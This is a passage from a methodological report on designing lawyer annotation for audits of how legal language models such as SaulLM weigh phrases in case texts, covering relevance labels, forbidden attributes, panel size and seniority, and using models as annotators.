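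The phrase "during a conflict" can therefore help to decide between murder and manslaughter. A quarrel alone is not enough to reduce murder to manslaughter in either system, but a defence lawyer would raise it. If an annotator labels the phrase irrelevant, any influence it has by itself will count as evidence against the model.

The problem does not arise in most of the audited cases. Andy causes only slight injuries in the axe and shovel case, and the victim of the single punch falls into a coma but does not die. Loss of control is a defence to murder, so annotators could reasonably label "had an argument" and "anger" irrelevant in these cases. In the single-punch case, Andy had also started the trouble by insulting the other man.

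The killing with a kitchen knife is a harder case. SaulLM's answer is "First-degree Murder", and the text describes Andy as "unleashing all his anger" on Bob. Together, "rushed" and "anger" lower the score for that answer by 0.18. A heat-of-passion plea would also weigh against first-degree murder, yet under the labels the effect of these words counts as unreliable. The text mentions no provocation, so the plea would probably fail, and the effect could be an accident of training. But even if Bob had attacked Andy's child a minute earlier, annotators who followed the direct-reason test would still label "anger" irrelevant.

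In the fist fight case, two men quarrel "over something trivial", and SaulLM answers "Manslaughter". Under the labels, the phrase "over something trivial" is not a proper ground for that verdict. But if the verdict refers to voluntary manslaughter, the phrase matters, because a trivial quarrel is weak provocation.

Rules differ between legal systems, so the annotation sheet has to say which one applies. "English-language law" is too broad. SaulLM's training texts came from the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Europe, and a lawyer from one of these places might label a dispute by rules that the others do not share.

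### Starting from the elements

A more dependable method is to list the elements of each possible answer before anyone labels a phrase. An element is a point the court must find to reach a verdict, such as an intention to kill. A phrase is relevant if it is evidence for or against a recognised defence or an element of any possible answer. Under this rule, a false promise is relevant to fraud even if other phrases also mention the deception, and a quarrel is relevant to murder wherever the law recognises provocation.

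The REACT benchmark's reasoning graphs, which set out the premises for each stage of a decision, offer a way to write such lists down. Chen, Wang and colleagues define a graph by four parts:

$$k = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{F})$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of stages, $\mathcal{F}$ the set of permitted steps between them, $\mathcal{P}$ the set of premises, and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of links between a premise and the stage it supports. For each link, annotators recorded a triplet $(o, z, d)$ of the evidence $o$, the explanation $z$ and the stage $d$.

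An auditor can adopt the triplet by requiring annotators to name an element whenever they label a phrase relevant. Suppose one lawyer labels "with an axe" relevant because it shows intent, and another because it makes the assault more serious. Their labels match, but they have applied the definition differently and may well disagree about a different weapon. The auditor would miss this difference if the annotators recorded only their labels.

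The graphs need some changes before they suit this kind of audit. REACT's annotators followed only the branch that leads to the correct decision, so they marked no evidence against it. An audit needs such evidence to recognise when a negative effect is sound. The legal graphs are also small, averaging three stages per offence, two of which are final verdicts. That is enough to decide whether somebody is guilty of one offence, but to choose between murder and manslaughter, the auditor would have to combine both offences in one graph.

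REACT's annotators were also told to add plausible findings when a clinical note lacked something they expected, such as a test result. This completes the chain of reasoning, but an auditor should not fill such gaps, because an added fact changes the case the model has to judge.

Drawing a graph takes experts a lot of time. Chen, Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that expands expert-designed outlines into full graphs, and they report that its output agrees well with the experts' annotations. An auditor could use such drafts if a lawyer checked every element and the model under audit did not help write them.

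### Where irrelevant ends and forbidden begins

The list of elements separates relevant phrases from the rest but cannot divide the rest into irrelevant and forbidden. That division matters in the robbery case, where SaulLM outputs "Robbery" for a judge but not for a volunteer. All 16 annotators labelled the occupation irrelevant rather than forbidden.

Their agreement is unsurprising, because Chen and colleagues inserted the occupation as a detail with no bearing on the verdict. But Chen and colleagues also present the case as an example of discrimination, and someone looking for discrimination has good reason to treat a person's occupation more strictly than the day of the week.

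If the annotators had labelled the occupation forbidden, its interaction with "a day's work" and "belongings" would have become unreliable. The table shows what that does to the reliable ratio, calculated from the effects that the paper displays:

| | Judge | Volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| Total strength of the displayed effects | 4.92 | 4.33 |
| Strength of the effects that involve the occupation | 0.41 | 0.06 |
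| Reliable ratio if the occupation is irrelevant | 78.7% | 81.8% |
| Reliable ratio if the occupation is forbidden | 74.1% | 80.4% |

The third row differs slightly from the reported ratios of 81.4% and 84.0%, presumably because those include effects that the figures omit. Relabelling the occupation doubles the gap between the two versions, from about three percentage points to about six. But the ratio for the judge is still 74.1%, which is too high to raise concern. The share of the strength that involves the occupation is more informative, at 8.4% for the judge and 1.4% for the volunteer. An auditor should publish this share for every forbidden attribute, alongside the reliable ratio.

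Even that share does not explain why the answer changes. When the victim is a programmer, the occupation adds 0.20 by itself and 0.22 through the same three-phrase interaction. The figures for the judge are almost identical, at 0.19 and 0.22, but SaulLM gives a different answer for the programmer, "Not mentioned". Chen and colleagues call the interactions containing the occupation important factors in the change of verdict, but the programmer case is a counterexample.

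They measured only the score for "Robbery", so they could not see whether the occupation had raised the score for "Not mentioned". To find out, an auditor would have to calculate the effects on the difference between the two scores. An occupation can also affect the score without changing the answer. For BAI-Law, "a judge" adds 0.29 by itself and another 0.23 in combination with "belongings", but the model answers "Robbery" for all five occupations.

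Neither irrelevant nor forbidden phrases are legal grounds for a verdict, but the auditor tolerates less influence from forbidden ones. Changing "Wednesday" to "Thursday" should not affect the verdict, and neither should changing "a judge" to "a volunteer". The rule for AND interactions lets an irrelevant phrase combine with a relevant one without penalty. This is sensible for words such as "walked" and "home", which help a reader follow the story. It is much less sensible for an occupation, because a model that gives more weight to a theft from a judge than to a theft from a volunteer is treating the two victims unequally.

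The auditor should therefore list the forbidden attributes before labelling starts, with a reason for each. The list cannot apply to every question. In an English murder case, the defence of loss of control involves comparing the defendant with a person of the same sex and age, so sex and age can be relevant. If the charge is assault on a police officer, the victim's occupation is an element of the offence. Annotators should first check whether a phrase bears on any of the elements, and consult the list only if it does not.

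One of the audit's labels shows why the list is useful. In the case with the wooden pickaxe, BAI-Law judges Andy for striking Bob, and the text calls Andy either "a miner" or "a former thief". Chen and colleagues treat both as occupations and label them irrelevant. Andy's past thefts do not show that he struck Bob, but they could easily prejudice a reader against him, so "forbidden" seems a better label for "a former thief". If BAI-Law were deciding his sentence, his criminal record might be relevant.

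### Words that predict the outcome without explaining it

A list written by lawyers will still miss some improper influences, because models can pick up signals that no lawyer would think of. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked for such signals in models that predicted the court's decisions. They distinguished legally irrelevant information from information that is forbidden as a ground for decision, such as the race of an accused person, but in their experiments they trained the models to ignore both.

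One distraction came from how the court writes its documents. About 2,600 of the 7,000 training cases in one dataset were inadmissible, meaning they failed the court's formal requirements, and the dataset counted them as cases without a violation. Almost all of them began with a standard sentence about the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. In admissible cases, this information was in a section that the dataset left out. The word "represented" was therefore a clue that a case was labelled as having no violation. When the researchers inserted it into the facts of cases with a violation, trained models changed their predictions.

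Paragraph numbers had a similar effect, since they were lower in the inadmissible cases. Removing them from the test cases lowered the baseline model's macro-F1 score, an accuracy measure that weights both outcomes equally, from 81.2 to 51.2. Any such trace left after the cases are edited belongs under forbidden, because it reveals the outcome without being a reason for it.

To find other distractions, T.Y.S.S and colleagues trained small decision trees, which classify a text by checking for a few words. They collected the words the trees used, removed them from the data and repeated the process. One of the researchers, a specialist in the court's case law, then sorted the collected words into genuine and spurious. This method uses an expert's time efficiently and catches words that nobody would have listed beforehand.

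She judged each word by whether it could, on its own, be part of legal reasoning. She rejected "religious" because it does not reveal the content of a legal norm. In "religious freedom", she considered "freedom" the legally relevant word. She also rejected "arrested", "detained" and "damage" for at least one of the tasks.

This test is too strict for a phrase that states a fact. If an applicant complains of unlawful detention, "detained" describes the act the court has to assess, although the word alone does not show whether the detention was lawful. The word would be relevant under the elements rule.

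"Religious" is a better example of a phrase that is irrelevant without being forbidden. A model should be able to combine it with "freedom" without being penalized, as it would be if the word were labeled forbidden. But if the word describes the applicant's identity and has nothing to do with the complaint, it belongs on the list of forbidden attributes.

T.Y.S.S and colleagues tested whether ignoring the distractions brought the models closer to expert judgement. For the task of predicting which rights the court had found violated, they compared the paragraphs that influenced the model most with those that experts had marked in an earlier dataset. Random selection gave an overlap of 36.7%. A model without paragraph numbers reached 41.9%, and one also trained to ignore the respondent state, the length of the text and the spurious words reached 46.0%. Micro-F1, one of the accuracy measures,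 fell only from 68.9 to 68.3, so the predictions depended little on the removed information. One expert's labels were enough to bring a small improvement, but the researchers warn that other experts might divide the words differently.

They also asked their expert to highlight paragraphs in 50 cases that she considered indicative of an eventual violation, and she already knew many of the decisions. An audit should avoid this instruction because a fact can indicate an outcome without being a reason for it. The respondent state is an example, since applicants bring certain complaints against some states more often than others. An annotator who knows the verdict may also mark whatever seems to fit it. For an audit, the instruction should ask for reasons, and the annotators should preferably not know how the court decided.

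### A model guideline

The guideline below combines these rules. The person who prepares the case first fills in a header with the question, the person being judged, the jurisdiction, the answer whose score the auditor will measure, the main alternatives, and the elements and defences for each. The list of forbidden attributes goes there as well. For each phrase, the annotator then works through four steps:

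1. If the phrase is evidence for or against a listed element or defence, label it relevant and name the element or defence.
2. If it is not, check whether it describes an act or result that belongs to somebody else, a listed attribute, or a trace of the outcome. If so, label it forbidden and write down which.
3. Label everything else irrelevant.
4. If the text or the law leaves one of these steps open, label the phrase unsure and write down what is missing.

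The legal audit had no unsure option, so an annotator who could not tell whether Andy and Bob had acted together still had to choose a label for "death". An auditor should not relabel an unsure phrase as irrelevant afterwards, because irrelevant phrases are treated leniently in the calculation. It is better to calculate the reliable ratio with each label the annotator considered possible and report the range. If the annotators had been unsure whether the judge's occupation was irrelevant or forbidden, the range for the displayed effects would have been 74.1% to 78.7%.

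The entries use the cases above. The borderline examples are the most useful because they show annotators where one label stops applying and another starts.

| Label | Definition | Clear example | Borderline example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Evidence for or against an element of the answer, an element of an alternative, or a recognised defence | "bit", when the question is whether Andy committed assault | "had an argument": relevant if the alternatives are murder and manslaughter and the jurisdiction recognises provocation; irrelevant if Andy caused only slight injuries and no defence depends on the quarrel |
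| Irrelevant | Not evidence on any element or defence, and in none of the forbidden groups | "Wednesday", in the street robbery | "religious": irrelevant if it only gives the topic of a complaint; forbidden if it describes the applicant's identity and has no connection with the complaint |
| Forbidden | Another person's act or its result, a listed attribute, or a trace of the outcome, unless it bears on an element or defence | "with a shovel", when Andy is being judged and the text says that Bob acted alone | "a policeman": forbidden if he is the victim of an ordinary robbery and occupation is on the list; relevant if the charge is assault on a police officer |
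| Unsure | The text or the law does not settle which of the other labels applies | "death", when Andy is being judged and the text leaves open whether he and Bob had agreed to attack Charlie | "slightly injured": an annotator who thinks that it matters only a little should choose relevant, because unsure is for missing information and not for weak evidence |

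## How many annotators, and how senior

An auditor with a budget for a fixed number of hours has to decide how many lawyers should label each phrase, and whether to use a few judges or a larger group of students.

### The panel in the legal audit

Chen and colleagues call their 16 annotators "legal experts and volunteers" in the main text and "legal experts" in the appendix. All 16 either work in the legal profession or study a law-related subject, and their experience ranges from two to twelve years. The appendix describes six of them in more detail. Three have more than eight years' experience as criminal trial judges, one assists a criminal trial judge, and two are studying for master's degrees in international law. For the other ten, the paper gives only the range of experience and a list of academic fields, including criminal procedure, international law and jurisprudence.

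Chen and colleagues do not say where the annotators trained or practised, although the audit covers both Chinese criminal cases and cases from the European Court of Human Rights. A criminal judge with ten years' experience is a senior annotator for an assault case but may never have handled a human rights complaint. The two students of international law could be better qualified to annotate the European cases.

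A footnote to the description of the panel mentions two senior experts with more than ten years in practice. The two people who picked the phrases fit the same description. If they are the same people and also voted, they labelled phrases they had already selected as informative, which may have inclined them towards "relevant". Giving the two jobs to different people is an easy way to avoid this.

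The published votes cover three cases and do not show who cast them. The three annotators who dissented on "hit" in the Andy and Bob case could be the three criminal judges, three students, or any other three members of the panel. Three other phrases also split the panel 13 to 3, and those dissenters are not identified either. The study therefore cannot show whether seniority mattered, though a column listing each annotator's years of practice would have been enough to check.

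### What more annotators buy

Suppose that each annotator labels a phrase correctly with probability $p$, and that their errors are independent. For an odd number of annotators $n$, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The sum adds up the chances of every outcome in which more than half of the annotators are right. If $p$ is 80%, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time, because there is a 51.2% chance that all three are right and a 38.4% chance that exactly two are. Five annotators reach 94.2% and nine reach 98.0%. The first few added annotators bring most of the gain, and going from nine to fifteen adds less than two percentage points.

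Independent errors are a strong assumption for annotators who went to similar law schools and read the same guideline. If they all misread the same 10% of phrases, perhaps because the guideline contains a mistake, no panel of any size can be right on more than 90% of phrases. In every column of the table, each annotator is right 80% of the time overall, and only the pattern of errors differs.

| Annotators | Errors are independent | Everyone misreads the same 10% of phrases | Errors cluster on hard phrases |
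|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% | 81.5% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% | 80.8% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% | 79.3% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 90.0% | 77.8% |

The last column assumes that an annotator has a 95% chance of being right on three quarters of the phrases and a 35% chance on the rest. On the hard quarter, a larger panel is more likely to choose the wrong label, because each annotator is more likely to be wrong than right. Adding annotators therefore eventually lowers the panel's overall accuracy.

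Something like this may have happened with the false promise in the bank loan case, which the panel labelled irrelevant. If the annotators chose that label by applying the direct-reason test as written, sixteen more people with the same instructions would probably have chosen it too. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of agreement measures, warns that homogeneous groups of experts may agree closely while amplifying their shared biases. It also notes that experts are often essential for legal texts, so replacing them with laypeople is not the obvious remedy. Recruiting lawyers who trained in different places and do different work, such as prosecutors and defence lawyers, should help more than adding more people from the same office.

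The published votes allow a rough check of how many annotators the legal audit needed. No phrase in the three cases drew more than three dissenting votes, so any seven of the 16 annotators would have produced the same 30 majority labels. A random panel of three would have disagreed with the full panel on about 1.1% of the phrases, and a single annotator on 4.0%. For easy cases, 16 annotators were far more than needed. This calculation measures only how stable the majority labels were and cannot detect an error that all 16 annotators made.

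### More annotators or more cases

If all 16 annotators labelled every case in the main study, they supplied 80,000 labels for 5,000 phrases. With three annotators per case, the same number of labels would have covered about 2,670 cases instead of 500.

Which is better depends on the claim the auditor wants to make. For an average reliable ratio, more cases usually help more. Suppose that the auditor calculates the ratio separately from each annotator's labels and then averages the results. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true average, is then

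$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_a^2/m}{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of cases, $m$ the number of annotators per case, $\sigma_c$ the spread of the ratios between cases, and $\sigma_a$ the spread between annotators who label the same case. Adding annotators per case shrinks only the second term, while adding cases shrinks both terms.

SaulLM's ratios have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points across the eight cases that test another person's acts or emotional wording, including the axe and shovel case. There is no published figure for the spread between annotators, so the next table uses an assumed 10 points. The budget is 480 sets of labels, where one set is one annotator's labels for one case.

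| Annotators per case | Cases | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30 | 3.0 points | ± 5.8 points |
| 5 | 96 | 1.7 points | ± 3.3 points |
| 3 | 160 | 1.3 points | ± 2.6 points |
| 1 | 480 | 0.9 points | ± 1.7 points |

Using one annotator per case would be a poor design, even though the formula favours it. With a single set of labels, nobody can tell a contested phrase from a clear one or measure how much annotators differ. The formula also assumes that annotators' errors cancel out over many cases. If one lawyer labels everything and is consistently strict about what counts as relevant, her strictness shifts every ratio in the same direction, and adding cases does not remove the shift. Rotating a larger pool of annotators across the cases reduces it.

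For a claim about a single case, it makes sense to ask more annotators about the same phrase, especially if the finding could stop a model's release. If an auditor reports that SaulLM relied on Bob's shovel when judging Andy, labels on 159 other cases don't support that claim.

### What seniority changes

Evidence on seniority comes mostly from outside law, and few of the studies separate experience from the other differences between professors and students. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 linguistics undergraduates with one senior researcher. The annotators read sentences from 22 TED talks and decided whether each expressed an evaluation. If it did, they chose whether it concerned feelings (Affect), people's behaviour or character (Judgement), or the quality of things (Appreciation), and they could choose more than one.

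The students had a semester of training, and two of them labelled each talk. The senior researcher labelled a random sample of 440 sentences, which the study treats as the correct answers. Imamovic and colleagues also tested three language models. They report the results as Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce:

| Label | Students with each other | Students with the senior researcher | Qwen with the senior researcher | Llama with the senior researcher | Mistral with the senior researcher |
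|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative or not | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Affect | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Judgement | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Appreciation | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The students' agreement is low throughout, and adding the senior researcher hardly changes it. The second column of figures doesn't isolate how well the students matched the senior researcher, because it covers all three annotators and so includes the students' disagreements with each other. But in the talks on entertainment, the students' agreement on whether a sentence was evaluative was among the highest for any subject, while agreement among all three annotators was among the lowest. Two junior annotators who agree may share a habit that an experienced annotator would correct.

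Low seniority is only one possible cause of the disagreement. None of the students was a native English speaker, and Imamovic and colleagues also blame fatigue and the lack of discussion between annotators. The guideline didn't specify whether to label what a sentence states or what it implies, and even students with excellent English disagreed about this. Senior annotators could have disagreed about it too, but only one senior researcher took part, so the study couldn't measure how often two would agree.

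*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) has the same limitation. It compared experts, students, crowd workers and a language model, and found that expert annotation had the highest quality, but only one person annotated the expert dataset.

Experts often disagree when they label the same material. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) note that even highly experienced clinicians commonly label the same phenomenon inconsistently. They list bias, judgement and slips among the causes, and used three intensive-care datasets to study how such labels affect models trained on them. Experience prevents some slips, but two consultants can still weigh the same facts differently.

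The difficulty of the text seems to matter at least as much as the annotator's seniority. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), subject specialists labelled the ten texts on which a set of language models disagreed most and the ten on which they disagreed least. Agreement between the specialists was 93% on the easy texts and 60% on the hard ones. Agreement between the researchers' own coders fell by a similar amount, while crowd workers had relatively low agreement on both groups of texts. The sample is small, but the size of the drop suggests that an audit of clear cases will make its experts look more reliable than they would be on contested ones.

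Trainees can do well on tasks with a definite answer. *VetScore* (2026), a study of answers to veterinary questions, used six practitioners with at least three years' experience and twelve students or recent graduates. The junior group generally agreed well with the practitioners, more so when checking facts than when scoring how much harm an error could do. One annotator's harm scores differed systematically in severity from the others'. A law student with a good guideline may be able to decide whether a phrase is evidence of a listed element, because that task resembles checking facts. Deciding whether an occupation should be forbidden requires more judgement about consequences.

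Training and experience appear to make annotators more consistent. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* reports that agreement on skin damage around wounds was higher among people with more relevant education and training and a good amount of self-confidence. The self-confidence finding is awkward because a confident annotator can be consistently wrong.

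Laypeople's votes can sometimes approximate an expert's label. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), German speakers recruited online labelled hate speech on TikTok, and one expert relabelled 120 items without seeing their answers. The expert matched the crowd's majority on 88.3% of the items, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged 0.65 between the expert and individual crowd workers but 0.47 among the crowd workers. This is consistent with individual workers making scattered errors that a majority vote can remove.

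Comparing laypeople with experts only on easy items makes the laypeople look better. *Why They Link* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.793 between crowd workers and experts on why people put links in social media posts. But the experts labelled only 775 posts on which the crowd had already reached a strong consensus, so the comparison left out the posts where expertise would have made the most difference.

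None of these tasks required knowledge of criminal law, and laypeople who don't know the elements of fraud cannot make up for that by pooling their votes. For a legal audit, the evidence supports using both senior and junior lawyers and reporting their votes separately. MedPAIR, the medical dataset, also relied on trainees, so the question of how senior annotators should be is not limited to law.

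A workable pool for the 80 clear and 20 contested cases proposed earlier would be six lawyers with at least eight years in the relevant field and six with two to four years. Three people label each clear case and seven label each contested one, always including lawyers from both groups. This requires 380 sets of labels, or about 32 cases per person, compared with 1,600 sets if 16 people labelled everything. These numbers are a judgement rather than a standard, but they leave enough overlap to see whether the senior lawyers vote differently on the same phrases.

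The senior members should not all come from one mentor or one firm. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three of the researchers were the experts, making 1,050 annotations each. One was a senior professor of communications and another was a junior scholar who had trained with that professor, so agreement between these two partly measures how well the training worked. The paper also argues that reasonable disagreements among experts are a reason not to treat their labels as the truth, and it judges models and crowds against the experts' agreement with each other.

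### Language models as substitute annotators

Auditors have reason to use a model as an annotator, because it can label thousands of phrases in the time a judge needs for one case. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) shows how replacing human annotators with a model can look acceptable on one measure and poor on another. Davide and Collovà studied Minerva-7B, an Italian language model that sometimes repeated a falsehood from its prompt. They altered the model's internal state to remove the influence of the false word, and annotators judged whether the answer improved, using five labels such as "corrected", "partial" and "degraded".

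One of the two original annotators was a language model, which used only three of the five labels over fifty judgements and never chose "degraded". Davide and Collovà replaced it with a second human. Of the two humans in the final version, one used four of the labels and the other used all five. After the change, agreement on whether an item was corrected or not corrected fell from a kappa of 0.76 to 0.68, but agreement on all five labels rose from 0.42.

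It is unclear how far kappa rose, because the paper gives the new value as 0.54 in one paragraph and 0.45 in the next. The abstract and two later passages also give 0.54, and the other published numbers support it. The annotators agreed on 68% of the 25 altered answers, and the final labels were 11 corrected, 5 partial, 6 unchanged and 3 degraded. If both annotators used the labels at those rates, they would agree on about 31% by chance, which gives a kappa of $(0.68 - 0.31)/(1 - 0.31)$, or about 0.54.

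The sample is too small to show much about models in general. On 25 answers, the fall from 0.76 to 0.68 corresponds to roughly one changed judgement. Davide and Collovà also renamed a confusing label after the first round, which may explain part of the improvement on the five-level scale. The model's failure to use two of the labels is more worrying for an audit, because a model that rarely chose "forbidden" could match lawyers' labels on most phrases and still miss the forbidden ones the audit is meant to find.

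Researchers have proposed formal tests for deciding when a model may take over. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with each human annotator $j$ in turn. Let $\rho_j^f$ be how often the model matches the rest of the panel at least as well as that annotator does, and $\rho_j^h$ how often the annotator matches it at least as well as the model does. The model beats annotator $j$ if the data reject, usually at the 5% level, the hypothesis that

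$$\rho_j^h - \rho_j^f \geq \varepsilon$$

A model passes the test, and can replace the annotators, if it beats at least half of them. The margin $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model's lower cost, so with a positive margin a model can pass even when the humans do slightly better. An auditor who uses the test should publish the margin and the reason for it.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) tests whether agreement in a mixed panel of humans and models is no worse, within statistical limits, than agreement in an all-human panel. The test works when different people label different items, which suits a rotating pool of lawyers, and around 100 labelled items, or the phrases from ten cases, are often enough. The researchers warn that a pass means little if the humans barely agree with each other, and that the test cannot detect errors the model shares with the humans.

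### Letting a model define what a model may rely on

A model annotator may have learned the same associations that the audit is meant to catch, such as the link between a shovel and an assault charge. If it labels "with a shovel" as relevant to the verdict on Andy, the audit will count the shovel's influence as legitimate, and the audited model will score better because the annotator shares its weakness.

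The Andy and Bob case shows how much this could matter. The effects displayed for SaulLM have a total strength of 6.67, of which 2.84, or 43%, is reliable under the lawyers' labels. If a model annotator failed to distinguish the two men and labeled "with a shovel", "injuring" and "death" relevant, the individual effects of these three phrases would add 2.16 to the reliable strength and raise the ratio to 75%. SaulLM would then appear to reason soundly despite its confusion in this case.

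An overall agreement score could easily hide the problem. In the three cases with published votes, the lawyers' majority label is "forbidden" for only four of the 30 phrases. A model that labelled all four relevant and matched the majority on the rest would still agree with the lawyers on 87% of the phrases. Comparisons of models with human annotators should therefore report agreement on forbidden phrases separately, and the test set needs enough cases with several defendants to include a useful number of these phrases.

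Models from different developers can still share the same errors. In the study of TED talks, Qwen, Llama and Mistral all tended to choose Affect. They gave the same label as the senior researcher to between 84% and 90% of the sentences that person had labelled Affect, but to only 16% to 22% of those labelled Judgement. A majority vote among the three would probably have kept that error. The reported agreement also slightly overstates how well the models match the senior researcher, because Imamovic and colleagues chose the prompt whose results best matched that person's labels on a separate sample.

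Models can still save the lawyers time without deciding any labels. The specialists' agreement fell from 93% to 60% on texts chosen because models disagreed about them, so an auditor could run several models over the phrases and send the disputed ones to seven lawyers instead of three. Every phrase would still need human labels, since models can agree on a wrong label. The auditor should also ask the annotators not to consult a chatbot while labelling, because using one would reintroduce the same circularity without leaving a trace in the data.

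## Collecting the labels and settling disagreements

Once the auditor has the cases, definitions and annotators, collecting the labels takes eight steps. Each step guards against a particular failure, which usually leaves traces in the data.

| Step | Failure it prevents | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft the guideline | Annotators use private definitions | Disagreements pile up on one kind of phrase, such as motives |
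| 2. Test it on a pilot | The guideline has no answer for awkward cases | Annotators often choose "unsure", or give the same label for different reasons |
| 3. Revise it | The same dispute returns in every case | Agreement on that kind of phrase does not improve after the pilot |
| 4. Train the annotators | People learn the task on cases that count | Agreement is lower in the first cases than in later ones |
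| 5. Label independently | Annotators copy someone else's labels | People who saw those labels match them more often than people who did not |
| 6. Measure agreement | Discussion hides how far the annotators differed | The only labels on file are unanimous |
| 7. Settle disputes by a fixed rule | Chance or rank decides a label | The reliable ratio shifts when the rule changes, or most changed labels move towards one person's view |
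| 8. Keep every vote | Nobody can check the earlier steps | The file has one label per phrase and no names or dates |

These steps largely follow a workflow that Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe in *Thomson*. They built a language model for legal and other professional work, and needed expert labels to check the AI judges that grade such a model's answers. The experts first label a small shared batch independently, discuss it as a group and update the guideline, in a round the team calls calibration. The experts then label the full set, and the team measures agreement and sends the disputed items back for discussion.

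Chen, Parker and colleagues attribute the workflow's success to its order, in which annotators label independently before any discussion and, after the main round, discuss only the disputed items. They also call skipping calibration the most common cause of low agreement, but they base this on experience and report no comparison of projects with and without a calibration round.

### Drafting and testing the guideline

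They recommend checking a draft guideline for known flaws before any annotator sees it, and cite *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines* (Ruan, Wang and Wan, 2024). Ruan, Wang and Wan searched 3,233 papers from three language-processing conferences held between 2020 and 2022 and found 227 guidelines for judging computer-generated text. Of these, 175 (77.09%) had at least one flaw. They sorted the flaws into ethical issues, unconscious bias, ambiguous definitions, unclear rating scales, missing edge cases, assumed prior knowledge, inflexible instructions and other flaws. Ambiguous definitions and unclear rating scales were the most common.

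The 77% describes the guidelines' wording, not the quality of the ratings people produced with them. The guidelines were for tasks such as rating summaries, which is quite different from labelling evidence in a criminal case. Four college students identified the flaws. Two checked each guideline, and a third decided if they disagreed. Ruan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.722 for the students' agreement, but they made students redo a day's work if its accuracy fell below 80%. If they calculated kappa after those corrections, it partly measures how well the students had learned to match the researchers.

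The list of flaws is still useful. Before 16 people started labelling, someone going through it could have noticed that the legal audit's definition of a relevant phrase was ambiguous and that the audit had no rule for defendants who act together.

Chen, Parker and colleagues have a language model write the first draft of the guidelines. They then revise it by hand against the eight categories and have a model look for remaining flaws. Revising by hand matters because Ruan and colleagues found flaws in more than half of the guidelines they generated with GPT-3.5. In an audit, the model under examination should neither write the draft nor check it.

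The pilot cases should be varied and include many edge cases, because a convenient sample will not provoke the disagreements the guideline has to resolve. In the legal audit's published votes on three cases, for example, none of the 30 phrases split the annotators between irrelevant and forbidden, so those cases did not test that boundary. A pilot of about ten cases could include joint attackers, a provoked killing and a victim whose occupation might matter. The auditor should leave these cases out of the final results, because the annotators have discussed them. Agreement in the pilot also does not reliably predict agreement in the main study, because the pilot is harder by design.

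Sometimes a pilot shows that the categories are too fine. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how language models respond to false statements, began with seven categories for labelling phrases. After several practice rounds, the researchers cut these to four because annotators could not reliably apply the finer distinctions. Merging categories raises agreement but loses detail. In the legal audit, merging "irrelevant" with "forbidden" would remove a distinction that the reliable ratio depends on, so the auditor would have to rewrite the rule that separates them instead.

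### Training without teaching people to copy

Annotators may need only a few rounds of training. In *Developing a cardiovascular disease risk factor annotated corpus* (2016), two medical students labelled a batch of Chinese medical records, compared results and settled their differences, and the researchers then added the errors to the guideline as examples. The students' agreement was low in the first round, but their F1 score was above 0.964 in every later one, where 1 means that both marked exactly the same things. Medical risk factors are more clear-cut than legal relevance, so lawyers will probably need more rounds.

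Annotators may agree more over time because they understand the task better, or because they have learned to predict how disagreements will be settled. In *Applicability Condition Extraction for Therapeutic Drug-Disease Relations* (2026), two graduate students labelled medical abstracts in batches of 200. One of the researchers settled every disagreement, and the students saw the corrected labels before they started the next batch. Their agreement rose from 61% to 86%, and either explanation could account for the rise.

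An auditor can test whether the final guideline contains what the annotators learned in their discussions by giving it to a lawyer who attended none of them. If her labels match the trained annotators' labels about as well as theirs match each other, it does. If hers match much less often, the annotators are relying on something unwritten.

If the guideline changes after labelling has started, the auditor should either have the earlier cases relabelled or report the versions separately. *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025) reports that its annotators marked outcomes in 360 clinical-trial abstracts under the first version of the guideline and in 140 under the second. Agreement on the first set, measured before the annotators reached any consensus, averaged a kappa of 0.748.

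### What the annotators should see

Each annotator needs the full text, the ten phrases, the guideline and the header with the question and the possible answers. The header should not reveal which answer the model gave. A lawyer who reads that the model chose "Assault" may start looking for facts that support assault, and her labels will then make the model's reasons look better than they are. The worked examples in the legal audit's annotation principles have this weakness, because Chen and colleagues state the model's verdict in each one and label the phrases with reference to that verdict.

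Under the elements rule, a phrase is relevant if it bears on any of the listed answers, so annotators don't need to know the verdict. The auditor can hide it and put the answers in random order. The auditor should also hide the model's own explanation, since it would draw annotators' attention to particular phrases. Annotators also shouldn't see the measured effects or know that some phrases are on the list because masking them changed the score.

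Keeping annotators from seeing other people's labels is harder, because sharing them looks like good training. *Pushback in a Haystack* used two native speakers for each of five languages. Those working on languages other than English first saw labels and reasoning from the lead annotator, who had worked from an English machine translation. They then added, removed or changed labels on the original text. This was meant to make everyone apply the categories consistently, and it saves time. But if two people edit the same starting labels, any label that neither changes counts as agreement.

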